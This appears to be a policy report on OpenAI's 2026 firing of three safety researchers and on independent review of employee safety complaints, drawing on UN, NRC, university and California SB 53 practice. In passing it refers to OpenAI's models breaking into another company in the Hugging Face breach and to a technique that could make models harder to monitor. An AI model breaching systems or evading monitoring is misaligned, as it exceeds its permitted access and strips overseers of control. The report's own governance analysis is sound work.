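On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company told reporters its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct.

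OpenAI has not published the findings, named the investigators or said who made the final decision. Under its usual procedure, the investigators would have been employees. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him he was no longer trusted, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

Each of the three has described a different reason for the dismissal. Their replies come from their posts on X and from their letter.

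| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and tried to follow the company's rules as they stood |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared company intellectual property, and senior people knew about his work with other companies |
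| Jasmine Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and opened a sensitive message by accident |

Korbak says he was told the reason in conversation, without details of what he had said or when, and got nothing in writing. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to him with specific concerns but predicted that it would not, because he considered the reasons a pretext.

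OpenAI disputes this account. It told NPR that the three fired employees had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In speaking to Fortune, it did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). So the two sides disagree about what the charges were and whether they were true.

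News reports have not cleared this up. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A later report, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), described a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. The researchers deny being the source for a September article in The Information about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

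The most specific allegation concerns Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood was one of the two organisations OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the Hugging Face breach.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because nobody can read them afterwards and people use the setting for privacy as well as to hide wrongdoing. But OpenAI's policy treats setting up an unauthorised communication channel as misconduct in itself, so the company might not have needed to know what the messages contained. It is not publicly known whether anyone had authorised the researchers to use Signal for this work.

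### How someone could check the three accounts

Wang's account would be the easiest to check. She says she asked IT to remove her access, IT failed to do so, and she told the executive within minutes of opening the sensitive email. Mail server and IT records should show when each of these events happened. If they match her account, it is difficult to see why the email alone would justify dismissal, though OpenAI may have had other evidence about her.

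Korbak's case depends more on the rules. Korbak and colleagues describe the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, with policies "being developed in real time", but OpenAI's general ban on disclosing confidential information was already in force. An investigator would need to find out what Korbak's managers had allowed him to tell METR, and whether he went beyond that. METR's staff would be useful witnesses, but METR declined to comment to NPR.

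According to the letter, Balesni worked on commitments between companies to keep AI systems monitorable "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", and checked with his managers as he went. Some of the people who would normally hear an appeal may therefore be witnesses who know firsthand whether he is telling the truth. Any director who discussed the work with him should give evidence and let someone else decide the case.

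None of this would fully settle the motive. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of an embarrassing incident, and OpenAI dismissed them about a month after METR published its report on the incident. This timing supports their suspicion. But while Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down AI development, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used it. If OpenAI had simply wanted to punish support for a slowdown, it could have punished hundreds of others. The September leak also gave the company an ordinary reason to look closely at who was talking to outsiders. It could have searched for a leaker and concluded too quickly that all three were leakers.

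### The letter to the safety bodies

On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that their abrupt dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak, and that people could no longer tell what was allowed if conduct that was normal a month earlier was now a reason for dismissal. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside organisations, with clear rules for it.

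The researchers asked the three bodies to hear their side and to share the letter widely within the company. They did not ask for their jobs back or for the investigation to be reopened, perhaps because they thought an appeal was hopeless or did not want to return. The letter was not a formal retaliation complaint, and it would be unfair to blame the SSC for not ruling on a case that nobody had brought to it. The committee could still have looked into the dismissals on its own initiative, since it was overseeing the investigation that two of the three researchers had worked on.

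OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company called its internal inquiry "thorough" and stood by the result. The reply also included the denial, quoted by Chan, that the firings were about safety or speaking out. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company also said the inquiry had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed. It praised their contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas.

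OpenAI largely agreed with the researchers on policy. An unnamed research leader had already told staff in a memo on 7 October that the company "strongly" supported the researchers' recommendations. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and METR is one of the embedded assessors announced in November.

None of the three bodies is publicly known to have replied to the letter, discussed it with the researchers or examined the dismissals. A body considering a confidential personnel matter may be right to stay silent, but employees deciding whether to trust the SSC cannot tell a confidential review from no review.

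### Has anyone outside OpenAI reviewed the dismissals?

No outside review of the dismissals is publicly known. The closest to one is the 29 October letter from House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, which had 11 sets of questions for OpenAI to answer by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Constantin reports that they wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

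The questions were good, but a letter cannot force a company to hand over its files. The people who wrote it were not neutral either. Casar had called the firings "outrageous" in early October, before the researchers had given their side, so a fair-minded observer might doubt that he was still open to persuasion.

Public authorities were already investigating OpenAI. California's Attorney General had issued a subpoena as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, and the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, had opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither investigation is known to cover the dismissals. A court might never decide who was right. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations, although he withheld judgment on whether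 the firings were acceptable.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons for keeping its evidence private. Former employees have some right to privacy, and a company that believes someone leaked a secret can't prove it publicly without revealing the secret again. But these reasons don't rule out a confidential review. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine internal records for six days. Critics thought this was too short, and the investigators called their own work "brief". The records of three dismissals are surely no more sensitive than the records of how OpenAI's models broke into another company.

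### Independent people at each stage

The table applies the six stages to the three main cases. "None known" means that OpenAI may have involved someone independent without saying so.

| Stage | Altman's removal and return | Aschenbrenner | Korbak, Wang and Balesni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Directors outside management received Sutskever's memo | The board received his security memo, and he says HR punished him for sending it | None known before the dismissals; the SSC was sent the letter afterwards |
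| Triage | Partly: two new directors hired the law firm | None known | None known |
| Investigation | WilmerHale, which the special committee hired and oversaw | None known | None known |
| Decision | Partly: the new directors, who joined under the deal that returned Altman | None known | None known |
| Remedy | Partly: the same board | None known | None known |
| Appeal | None known | None known | None known |

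The chief executive was the only person known to have received an outside investigation. One defence is that his removal had nearly destroyed the company, and no employer can have lawyers read 30,000 documents every time it dismisses someone. But a dismissed researcher's complaint needs a much smaller investigation. In Wang's case, one outsider with access to the email and IT records might have been enough.

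WilmerHale criticised the old board for removing Altman without a full inquiry or a chance to respond. The three researchers also make a similar complaint in their letter. They describe a rumour inside OpenAI that they had shared a board-level memo, and say that nobody ever put this to them. OpenAI may not have relied on the rumour, and the reported phone checks suggest that its investigators dealt with the researchers directly before the company dismissed them. But if the rumour did count against them, OpenAI repeated in 2026 the mistake that its own lawyers had found in Altman's dismissal.

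## What does the experience of other organisations show?

Surveys, court decisions and hotline records from other industries give broader evidence of what normally happens to someone who complains inside a company, which the OpenAI cases cannot show. Several public institutions have also had to judge complaints about themselves for decades, and some changed their methods after doing it badly.

Campaigners often tell AI employees that about three-quarters of successful American securities whistleblowers complained inside their company first, and that over 90 per cent of retaliation cases involve people who complained internally. Both figures have a real source. Together they suggest that most people complain internally. They also suggest that doing so is more dangerous than going outside the company, but they don't establish this.

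### Who complains internally first?

The three-quarters figure comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which pays rewards to people whose information leads to a large enough penalty. Platt (2023), in *Going Dark(er)*, quotes the relevant line from each of the SEC's annual reports. In the 2021 report, more than 75 per cent of the insiders who won awards had raised their concerns internally or "understood that their supervisor or relevant compliance personnel knew of the violations". In the previous seven reports, the share was about 80 to 85 per cent.

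So the figure includes some people who may have complained to nobody, because they believed the company already knew. It also describes a small group. The SEC made awards to 108 people in the 2021 financial year, according to Proskauer's *SEC Releases FY 2021 Whistleblower Program Annual Report* (2021). About 60 per cent of them, or roughly 65 people, were insiders, and about 49 of those insiders fell into the "internal first" category. People whose companies fixed the problem after an internal complaint probably had no reason to go to the SEC, so they are missing from the count. The SEC dropped the figure from its 2022 report without explanation, as Platt points out.

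A survey of ordinary employees is a better guide to what most people do when they see misconduct. In 2011 the Ethics Resource Center, an American nonprofit, asked private-sector workers whether they had seen misconduct and whom they had told. The Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) found that only 3 per cent of first reports went to someone outside the company. About 18 per cent of those who reported misconduct went outside at some point, most of them after trying an internal route, and 2 per cent went only to outsiders.

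AIWI expects AI employees to report concerns internally first at least as often as the SEC's award winners did, because regulators know so little about what happens inside the companies. That seems right, since an engineer who wants a safety test finished this week will naturally start with the people who can restart it.

In the same survey, about 83 per cent of people who made a report told their supervisor at some stage, while 16 per cent used a hotline. A company could therefore set up an excellent independent committee that most complaints never reach, because managers listen sympathetically but do nothing.

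*Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) analysed 868 cases from a British advice line for whistleblowers. Employees generally made two or even three attempts inside the organisation before they went outside, if they went outside at all, and tended to choose a more independent recipient each time. People who ring an advice line have probably had more trouble than most, so the study cannot show how often a first complaint succeeds. But it suggests that employees care most about independence after someone has turned them down, which is when OpenAI's published policy stops offering them a next step.

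### Does complaining internally lead to more retaliation?

The claim about retaliation comes from a working paper that the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto announced in *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures* (January 2024). The lead author, Stephen Kohn, is a founding partner of the firm and chairs the board of the National Whistleblower Center. His co-authors also worked at the firm.

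*Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, examines reported decisions from 2010 to 2018 under two American laws that protect people who report securities violations. It describes 102 cases in which the record made clear how the employee had reported. The alleged retaliation was for an internal report only in 91 per cent of these cases, for a report to the government only in 5 per cent, and for both in 4 per cent. Only 19 of the cases had ended in a ruling that the retaliation was illegal, and 18 of those involved employees who had reported only internally.

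From this, Kohn and colleagues conclude that internal reporters "face higher rates of retaliation". The data cannot show a rate, because the study counted only people who suffered retaliation. If nearly everyone reports internally, nearly all the victims will be internal reporters, even if reporting internally is no more dangerous than reporting externally.

Suppose that 100 insiders report wrongdoing, 90 of them internally and 10 to a regulator, and that everyone has a 20 per cent chance of retaliation. Then 18 internal reporters and 2 external ones suffer retaliation, so 90 per cent of the retaliation cases are internal. In the table, only the risk for those who report to the regulator changes.

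| Risk for the 90 internal reporters | Risk for the 10 external reporters | Internal cases | External cases | Internal share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 20% | 40% | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| 20% | 10% | 18 | 1 | 95% |

Even if going to the regulator were twice as dangerous, more than four-fifths of the victims would still be people who had complained internally. The first and last rows differ by a single case, so we could not tell them apart with a sample of 19 rulings.

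A rough comparison of Kohn's cases with the Ethics Resource Center's survey gives mixed results. People who reported outside their organisation at some point were 18 per cent of reporters in the survey but only 9 per cent of Kohn's cases, which fits the idea that going outside is safer. People who reported only outside were 2 per cent of reporters but 5 per cent of cases, which suggests the opposite. Neither comparison deserves much weight, because the survey covered every kind of misconduct while the cases concerned securities law, and 5 per cent of the 102 cases is about five people.

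The sample also leaves out people who settled, gave up or never sued. The order of events matters too. If a company dismisses an employee for complaining internally and she then goes to the SEC, the retaliation was for the internal complaint, even if the regulator later helped her.

Kohn may still be right about the risk. A company cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, and people can report to the SEC anonymously. Kohn and colleagues think this anonymity has helped to protect external reporters, which is plausible. Finding out would require following a large group of people from the day they report, by whatever route, and counting how many suffer retaliation.

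Employees of AI companies have heard a stronger version of the claim than the evidence supports. In December 2025 AIWI wrote that 95 per cent of retaliation cases "documented by the SEC" concerned people who first reported internally. The figure matches Kohn's 18 out of 19, but that came from rulings in employees' retaliation cases, not a count by the SEC. A month later AIWI used the "over 90%" figure and said, more carefully, that raising concerns internally "may actually increase" the personal risk. Its advice to see an independent lawyer before making a serious complaint is sensible whichever reporting route is safer.

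### How common is retaliation?

The 20 per cent in the example is based on the 2011 survey. In that survey, 22 per cent of employees who reported wrongdoing said they had experienced retaliation, according to CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012). Among those who saw wrongdoing but did not report it, 46 per cent gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

The Ethics Resource Center's successor later found a much higher rate. Its chief executive, Patricia Harned, told Corporate Compliance Insights that nearly eight in ten American employees who reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation. A change that large probably partly reflects differences in the survey's questions or sample, though employers may also have become harsher. Both figures also depend on what employees believed, and someone who gets a poor performance review after a complaint may not know whether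 the two are connected.

So nobody can give an AI engineer a reliable probability of retaliation. But the surveys do show that retaliation is common enough for a reasonable person to fear it, and that many people stay silent because of that fear.

Who receives an employee's complaint may matter more than whether that person is inside or outside the company. Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe a 1998 analysis by Dworkin and Baucus of 33 employees who were fired for whistleblowing. The internal whistleblowers usually failed to stop the wrongdoing, partly because most had complained directly to managers who were involved in it. They also tended to be fired immediately, while the external whistleblowers tended to be fired after a delay. Because everyone in the sample had been fired, the analysis can't show how likely whistleblowers are to be fired. But it is a good description of what could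 happen to the engineer in the invented example if her report went to the officer who approved the launch.

### Do companies benefit from internal hotlines?

The best evidence in favour of internal channels comes from two accounting professors, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. Their paper, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), uses records of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other firms, supplied the records. According to AIWI, Anthropic also uses NAVEX's software for anonymous reports.

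Stubben and Welch measured how actively each company's staff and managers used its reporting system by looking at the number of reports, how much information they contained and how often managers reviewed them. Companies with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts.

The professors' 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, gives the sizes of these effects for an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. It compares companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a typical gap between a company and the average.

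| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Companies whose hotlines received more complaints faced fewer lawsuits, although one might expect a company with more wrongdoing to have more of both. Stubben and Welch explain this by saying that all companies have problems, and those with busy hotlines hear about them in time to act. They also found no sign that heavier hotline use led to more reports to regulators.

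These are correlations, and good management could separately cause both more hotline use and fewer lawsuits. The companies that used their hotlines most were older and more profitable. In a subsample of large companies, those with weak corporate governance used theirs less. If good management explains the correlation, a badly run company would gain little by installing the same software.

Stubben and Welch didn't test whether anyone got a fair hearing. They had no names or text from individual reports, and they didn't compare independent reviewers with dependent ones. A company could reduce its legal bills by fixing problems early, or by learning which employees were unhappy and settling with them quietly.

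Lawsuits are a poor measure of success for AI developers. If someone complains that a company cut a biological weapons test short, and the model turns out to be harmless, nobody sues, even though the complaint was right. The lesson that does apply to AI developers is that a director should not be pleased just because the quarterly list of complaints is short.

Institutions that changed who judged complaints against them can help show how independent a review body needs to be, which these figures don't settle.

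### The United Nations

The UN has immunity from national courts, so its employees generally cannot sue it for unfair dismissal. It has to provide its own justice system, in which the employer is always a party.

Until 2009, a United Nations employee who contested a decision went first to a Joint Appeals Board, a panel of fellow employees who served as volunteers. The board could only make a recommendation to the Secretary-General, who headed the organisation the complaint was against. An employee who was still unhappy could go to an Administrative Tribunal, whose rulings were binding but often came years after the event. One legal unit in the personnel department both reviewed contested decisions for management and defended them before the boards.

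The UN's member states, through the General Assembly, asked for outside experts to examine the organisation's internal justice system. These experts, known as the Redesign Panel, reported in 2006 that the administration of justice at the UN was "neither professional nor independent". They also found the system slow, short of resources and below basic standards of due process. They recommended replacing the volunteers with professional judges rather than training them better.

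The new system opened in July 2009. A UN Dispute Tribunal hears cases first, and a UN Appeals Tribunal can review its judgments. Several rules keep the judges out of management's control:

- An Internal Justice Council proposes candidates, and the General Assembly elects them. Staff and management each choose one of their own people and one outside lawyer for the council, and those four choose a fifth member to chair it.
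- Judges serve one seven-year term and cannot be reappointed, so they have no reason to please anyone for the sake of a second term.
- Only the General Assembly can remove a judge, and only for misconduct or incapacity.
- After leaving the Dispute Tribunal, a judge cannot take a non-judicial job at the UN for five years.

The last rule deals with reviewers who hope to become executives at the company or consultants to it. Companies rarely mention this temptation, but upholding a complaint could hurt such a reviewer's chances, even if they own no shares in the company.

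Management still gets a chance to correct itself. In most cases an employee must first ask for a "management evaluation", which is supposed to take 30 or 45 days depending on where she works. During the evaluation, a judge can suspend the disputed decision if it appears unlawful, the matter is urgent and the harm would be irreparable. Under its rules, the tribunal should consider such requests within five working days. The internal review can therefore be quick and not very independent, because a judge can re-examine the facts afterwards.

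The tribunals have also dealt with secrecy. In a case brought by Guido Bertucci, a former UN director, the UN refused to hand over documents about an appointment. The Appeals Tribunal held in 2011 that judges could order the UN to produce relevant documents. If the UN objected that a document was confidential, it could ask the judge to inspect it before the other side saw it. AI companies often give secrecy as a reason for keeping disputes internal, and inspection by a judge is a fairly simple answer to that concern.

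The new system has serious gaps. If the Dispute Tribunal overturns a dismissal, the UN may pay compensation, normally limited to two years' net base salary, instead of taking the employee back. Whistleblowers have had particular difficulty, as the case of James Wasserstrom shows. Wasserstrom, a UN official in Kosovo, reported suspected corruption and then complained of retaliation. The UN's Ethics Office found none. The Dispute Tribunal ruled in his favour and awarded him $65,000, but in 2014 the Appeals Tribunal overturned the judgment because the Ethics Office only made recommendations and so had taken no decision that a judge could review.

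The same reasoning could block appeals from other advisory bodies. If OpenAI's Compliance team concluded that the right people had considered a danger, an appeal panel with power to review "decisions" might find that this conclusion was not a decision it could review. In 2017 the UN gave whistleblowers a partial remedy. If the Ethics Office finds no sign of retaliation, the employee can ask an ethics official from another part of the UN system to look again.

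The public can measure much of the tribunals' work, because the tribunals publish their judgments with reasons and the Secretary-General reports each year on how many cases are filed and how they end. Outsiders can read why an employee lost, which is impossible at any AI company. But the reports cannot show how many employees were too frightened to file a case.

An AI company resembles the UN in that it controls the evidence and there may be no court to hear many of the safety complaints. But the UN has tens of thousands of employees and a steady supply of disputes, while a permanent tribunal for a single AI company might have no cases for months. The company also has no equivalent of the General Assembly, which is above management and can elect judges without its approval. And UN judges mostly decide whether the organisation treated an employee lawfully. They would be a good model for the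 retaliation complaint, but less so for safety complaints, because they don't decide questions such as whether a peacekeeping mission is too dangerous.

### The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The closest model for disagreements about danger is at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power stations. Since 1980, NRC engineers who think the agency has approved something unsafe have been able to file a formal dissent, now called a Differing Professional Opinion.

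The NRC's procedure, set out in Management Directive 10.159, begins with an attempt to settle the matter informally. If that fails, the employee writes down the agency's position, how their own view differs and what could happen if the agency is wrong. This is useful because it defines the question that reviewers must answer. Someone with a safety concern at OpenAI has no comparable way to define that question, so Compliance may answer a different one from the one they raised.

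A senior manager, usually the head of the office responsible for the subject, then sets up a panel for that case alone. It normally has three members with relevant knowledge who did not work on the disputed decision. The manager appoints two, including the chair. The third comes from a list the employee proposes.

The panel interviews the employee, agrees a summary of the issues with them, studies the evidence and writes a report. The manager who set up the panel, rather than the panel itself, decides the case after reading the report. An employee who disagrees can appeal to the agency's top staff official, the Executive Director for Operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. Once the case is over, the employee can ask the NRC to publish the file, with sensitive material removed.

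This panel is not an independent tribunal by the standards of the European Court of Human Rights, because everyone on it usually works for the agency and the manager who makes the decision may be defending their own office's position. Letting the employee choose a panel member still helps a lot. That member will probably take the dissent seriously, and can press for missing documents and refuse to sign a weak report. The other two members also have to argue for dismissing the concern in front of someone the employee trusts.

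Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station on the Californian coast, filed a dissent under this procedure in July 2013. He argued that new research on nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence, and that it should shut down until its owner proved it safe. A panel examined his argument and disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. He got a reasoned answer to a technical question, and the public could eventually read both sides. But the process took about 14 months, and the reactors ran throughout.

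An AI company could not take fourteen months, which is longer than some models stay on the market. The NRC's target for deciding a case is 120 days, and even that would be far too slow for an engineer whose launch is a week away.

An older dispute suggests that more independent reviewers can reach a more balanced result. In 1991, Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, began to object to rules that let power stations keep running with certain cracks in their steam generator tubes, which contain radioactive water. Nearly ten years later, the agency asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to act as the panel reviewing his objections. The committee is required by law and consists mainly of outside experts. In 2001 it found merit in several of Hopenfeld's points without accepting his whole case, and the NRC added work on them to its research plans. One case cannot prove that the outside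 experts made the difference, but it is unclear why the agency needed to wait so long to consult them.

The NRC also checks what its staff think of the process. Its inspector general, who sits outside the normal management line, commissions regular surveys of the agency's safety culture. In 2018 the NRC completed a separate study of reprisals against people who raised differing views. Some employees believed their careers had suffered afterwards, and others said they had kept quiet for fear of the same. A written ban on retaliation, a formal panel and a right of appeal had not made everyone feel safe to raise a differing view.

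That purpose is the biggest difference from an AI company. The NRC does not sell electricity, so upholding a dissent may embarrass it but loses it no revenue, whereas an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor. The company's managers have a larger *k* in the earlier calculation, and would need stronger safeguards than the NRC's to be equally trustworthy. The two are otherwise closely similar. Both have many employees qualified to judge a technical dispute, and the NRC normally receives only a handful of these dissents a year. A company could copy the three-person panel within weeks and at very little cost.

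### Research misconduct at American universities

Universities have the same financial conflict of interest as companies. When a scientist is accused of faking data, the university that employs them usually investigates, and it may lose grants, prestige and a prominent professor if it finds that the accusation is true.

The US government leaves the investigation to the university but monitors it. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, oversees cases that involve research funded by the department's public health agencies. A university must promise to follow federal rules before it can receive the money. The rules cover plagiarism and fabricating or falsifying data, but not honest errors or differences of opinion.

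A case begins with an inquiry into whether there is enough substance to investigate. If there is, a committee investigates fully and a senior university official decides the result. Under revised rules that universities had to follow from January 2026, the inquiry should take no more than 90 days and the investigation no more than 180, though both can be extended. The university must make reasonable efforts to exclude investigators with personal, professional or financial conflicts of interest.

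The university then sends the committee's report and evidence to the ORI. The office can accept the findings, ask for more work or reach its own conclusions, and the department can ban a scientist from receiving federal money. An accused scientist can contest the government's findings before an administrative law judge. The committee is more trustworthy mainly because it has to write everything down for a reader it doesn't control.

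The government body that first decides a case has been wrong as well. In 1986 Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher in Boston, questioned data in a paper by her supervisor, Thereza Imanishi-Kari. In 1994 the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) found Imanishi-Kari guilty of 19 counts of misconduct. An appeals panel cleared her of all 19 two years later, after a full hearing in which she could challenge the evidence. An outside body determined to find fault can harm an innocent person as much as a loyal insider can harm an honest complainant, so decisions by either should be open to appeal.

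At Duke University, officials undermined an outside review by controlling what the reviewers saw. Anil Potti, a cancer researcher there, claimed he could predict which drugs would work for a patient, and Duke used his methods in clinical trials. A medical student in the laboratory wrote down serious doubts in 2008. Outside statisticians also found errors, and in 2009 Duke suspended the trials and asked two independent experts to examine the methods. University officials did not give the experts a new critique from the statisticians. The experts gave a favourable opinion, and Duke restarted the trials in early 2010. It stopped them for good later that year. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had used false data, and he neither admitted nor denied the finding.

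The two experts had no stake in the outcome and probably did honest work with the material they had. The safety officer in the invented example could mislead an outside law firm in the same way.

Federal rules require a university to secure the relevant research records by the time it tells a scientist about an accusation against them, so that nobody can alter or delete the records. An AI company could easily do the same by having whoever receives a complaint about a safety test copy the logs before telling the team that ran it. Neither OpenAI's policy nor section 4 of Anthropic's contains such a rule.

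The main measures of the system's results are counts. Universities report each year on the allegations they received and the inquiries they opened, and the ORI publishes summaries of cases in which it finds misconduct, usually around ten a year. Readers can learn little from these numbers about how many true complaints universities dismiss at the first stage, and even less about what happens to the people who complained. In a 1995 study for the ORI, about two-thirds of the whistleblowers who responded said they had suffered at least one bad consequence.

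Complainants generally have a weak position. They are witnesses, not parties, so they have no right to appeal if the university clears the accused. Universities must take reasonable steps to protect them from retaliation, but the government proposed detailed standards for this in 2000 and never finished them. An AI company that copied the whole system could investigate rule-breaking reasonably well, but it would give poor protection to the engineer who reported it.

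An AI company's review body would also lack an outside overseer like the Office of Research Integrity (ORI). Universities cooperate with the ORI because they depend on federal money, and the penalties can be large. In 2019 Duke paid $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified data from a different laboratory to obtain grants. No public body has similar power over an AI company's income, or a routine right to read its investigation files.

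The hardest case for a university is an accusation against its own president. In late 2022 The Stanford Daily, a student newspaper, reported allegations of altered images in papers by Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist who was then president of Stanford University. Stanford's trustees appointed a special committee to oversee a review. One committee member stepped down after the newspaper reported that his investment firm had an $18 million stake in a company Tessier-Lavigne had co-founded.

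The committee hired a former federal judge to run the inquiry, and he brought in five prominent scientists from other institutions to judge the papers. They found that Tessier-Lavigne had not falsified data himself, but that other people in his laboratories had manipulated some. They also found that he had failed to correct the record properly. He announced his resignation in July 2023. The trustees had chosen the reviewers and the university paid for them, much as OpenAI's board did with WilmerHale. But Stanford published the scientists' full report, which covered each paper in turn, so anyone who doubted their independence could check their reasoning.

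## What independence does the law require of internal channels?

American universities must follow federal rules when they investigate their own scientists. Since January 2026 the largest AI developers have also had legal duties when staff complain about safety. California acted first, and Illinois and Connecticut have copied much of its law. The European Union has extended its general whistleblower rules to AI, and companies listed on American stock exchanges have an older duty covering complaints about accounting.

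Most of these rules cover how a complaint reaches the company and what happens if the company punishes the person who made it. They deal much less with who decides whether the complaint is right.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans retaliation by companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also provide an internal channel. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions in January. By July, METR (2026) listed Google, Anthropic and xAI alongside OpenAI as developers with duties under laws of this kind.

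The main provision is section 1107.1(e) of California's Labor Code, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. A large developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees, the safety staff whom the law specially protects, can anonymously report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53's safety rules. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

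The engineer in the invented example could almost certainly use this channel, because her job is to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the ten-day test was in the company's published framework, she would not have to show that the model was dangerous, since breaking the framework is itself a violation. But the company could send her its first update weeks after the launch.

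SB 53 does not define a "reasonable" process. The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees will avoid a channel run by the company's own lawyers or by an executive whom a complaint might accuse. A company could let the officer who approved a launch handle complaints about it, and argue that this was reasonable because that officer understands the tests best. A court might well disagree, but employees would have to decide whether to report long before it ruled.

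It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the term, read broadly, could include everyone who works on information security. Read narrowly, it could include only part of the safety team, in which case very few people could have written an anonymous report. The law does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the writer. It also excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes part of the problem to late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

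Another gap is that an employee can use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has "reasonable cause" to believe it. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel as the law intends and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed her.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or evaluation and by requiring better security (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Neither change would affect how a company handles complaints.

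### Complaints about an officer or director

SB 53 has one rule about conflicts of interest in the internal channel. If an employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share reports with officers and directors every quarter "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director".

This is a narrow recusal rule. It exempts the company from sharing the quarterly report with the accused person, but does not forbid sharing it. It also does not require the company to find an independent person to decide the complaint. A company that let an executive investigate himself might comply with this rule, although a court could still find that the process as a whole was not reasonable.

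The rule also depends on what the employee alleges. If the engineer wrote only that project managers had stopped her test, she would not have accused an officer, even if an officer had approved the result. Keeping an accused chief executive off a distribution list also does little to make the investigators independent, since they may all work for him. The European Court of Human Rights objected to much the same arrangement in *Findlay*.

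The quarterly reports are still useful. Like Anthropic's updates to its board, they cover complaints the company rejected, but they must also include the company's response. The accused person's colleagues on the board would also learn of a complaint that might otherwise have stayed with management.

Starting in January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make to the state. The law requires no such summary of reports made inside companies, so the public still won't learn how many there are or what happens to them.

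### California's remedies for retaliation

SB 53 is much stronger on retaliation complaints, because a court decides them. The employee must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in what the company did to her. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons if she had never reported anything. That is a demanding standard, and it applies to the company, which holds most of the evidence.

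This could decide a case like Leopold Aschenbrenner's, in which OpenAI cited a leak as the reason for his dismissal and he blamed his security memo. SB 53 did not exist in 2024 and might not have covered the memo. If it had applied, he would have had to show only that the memo contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would then have needed strong proof that it would have dismissed him for the leak alone.

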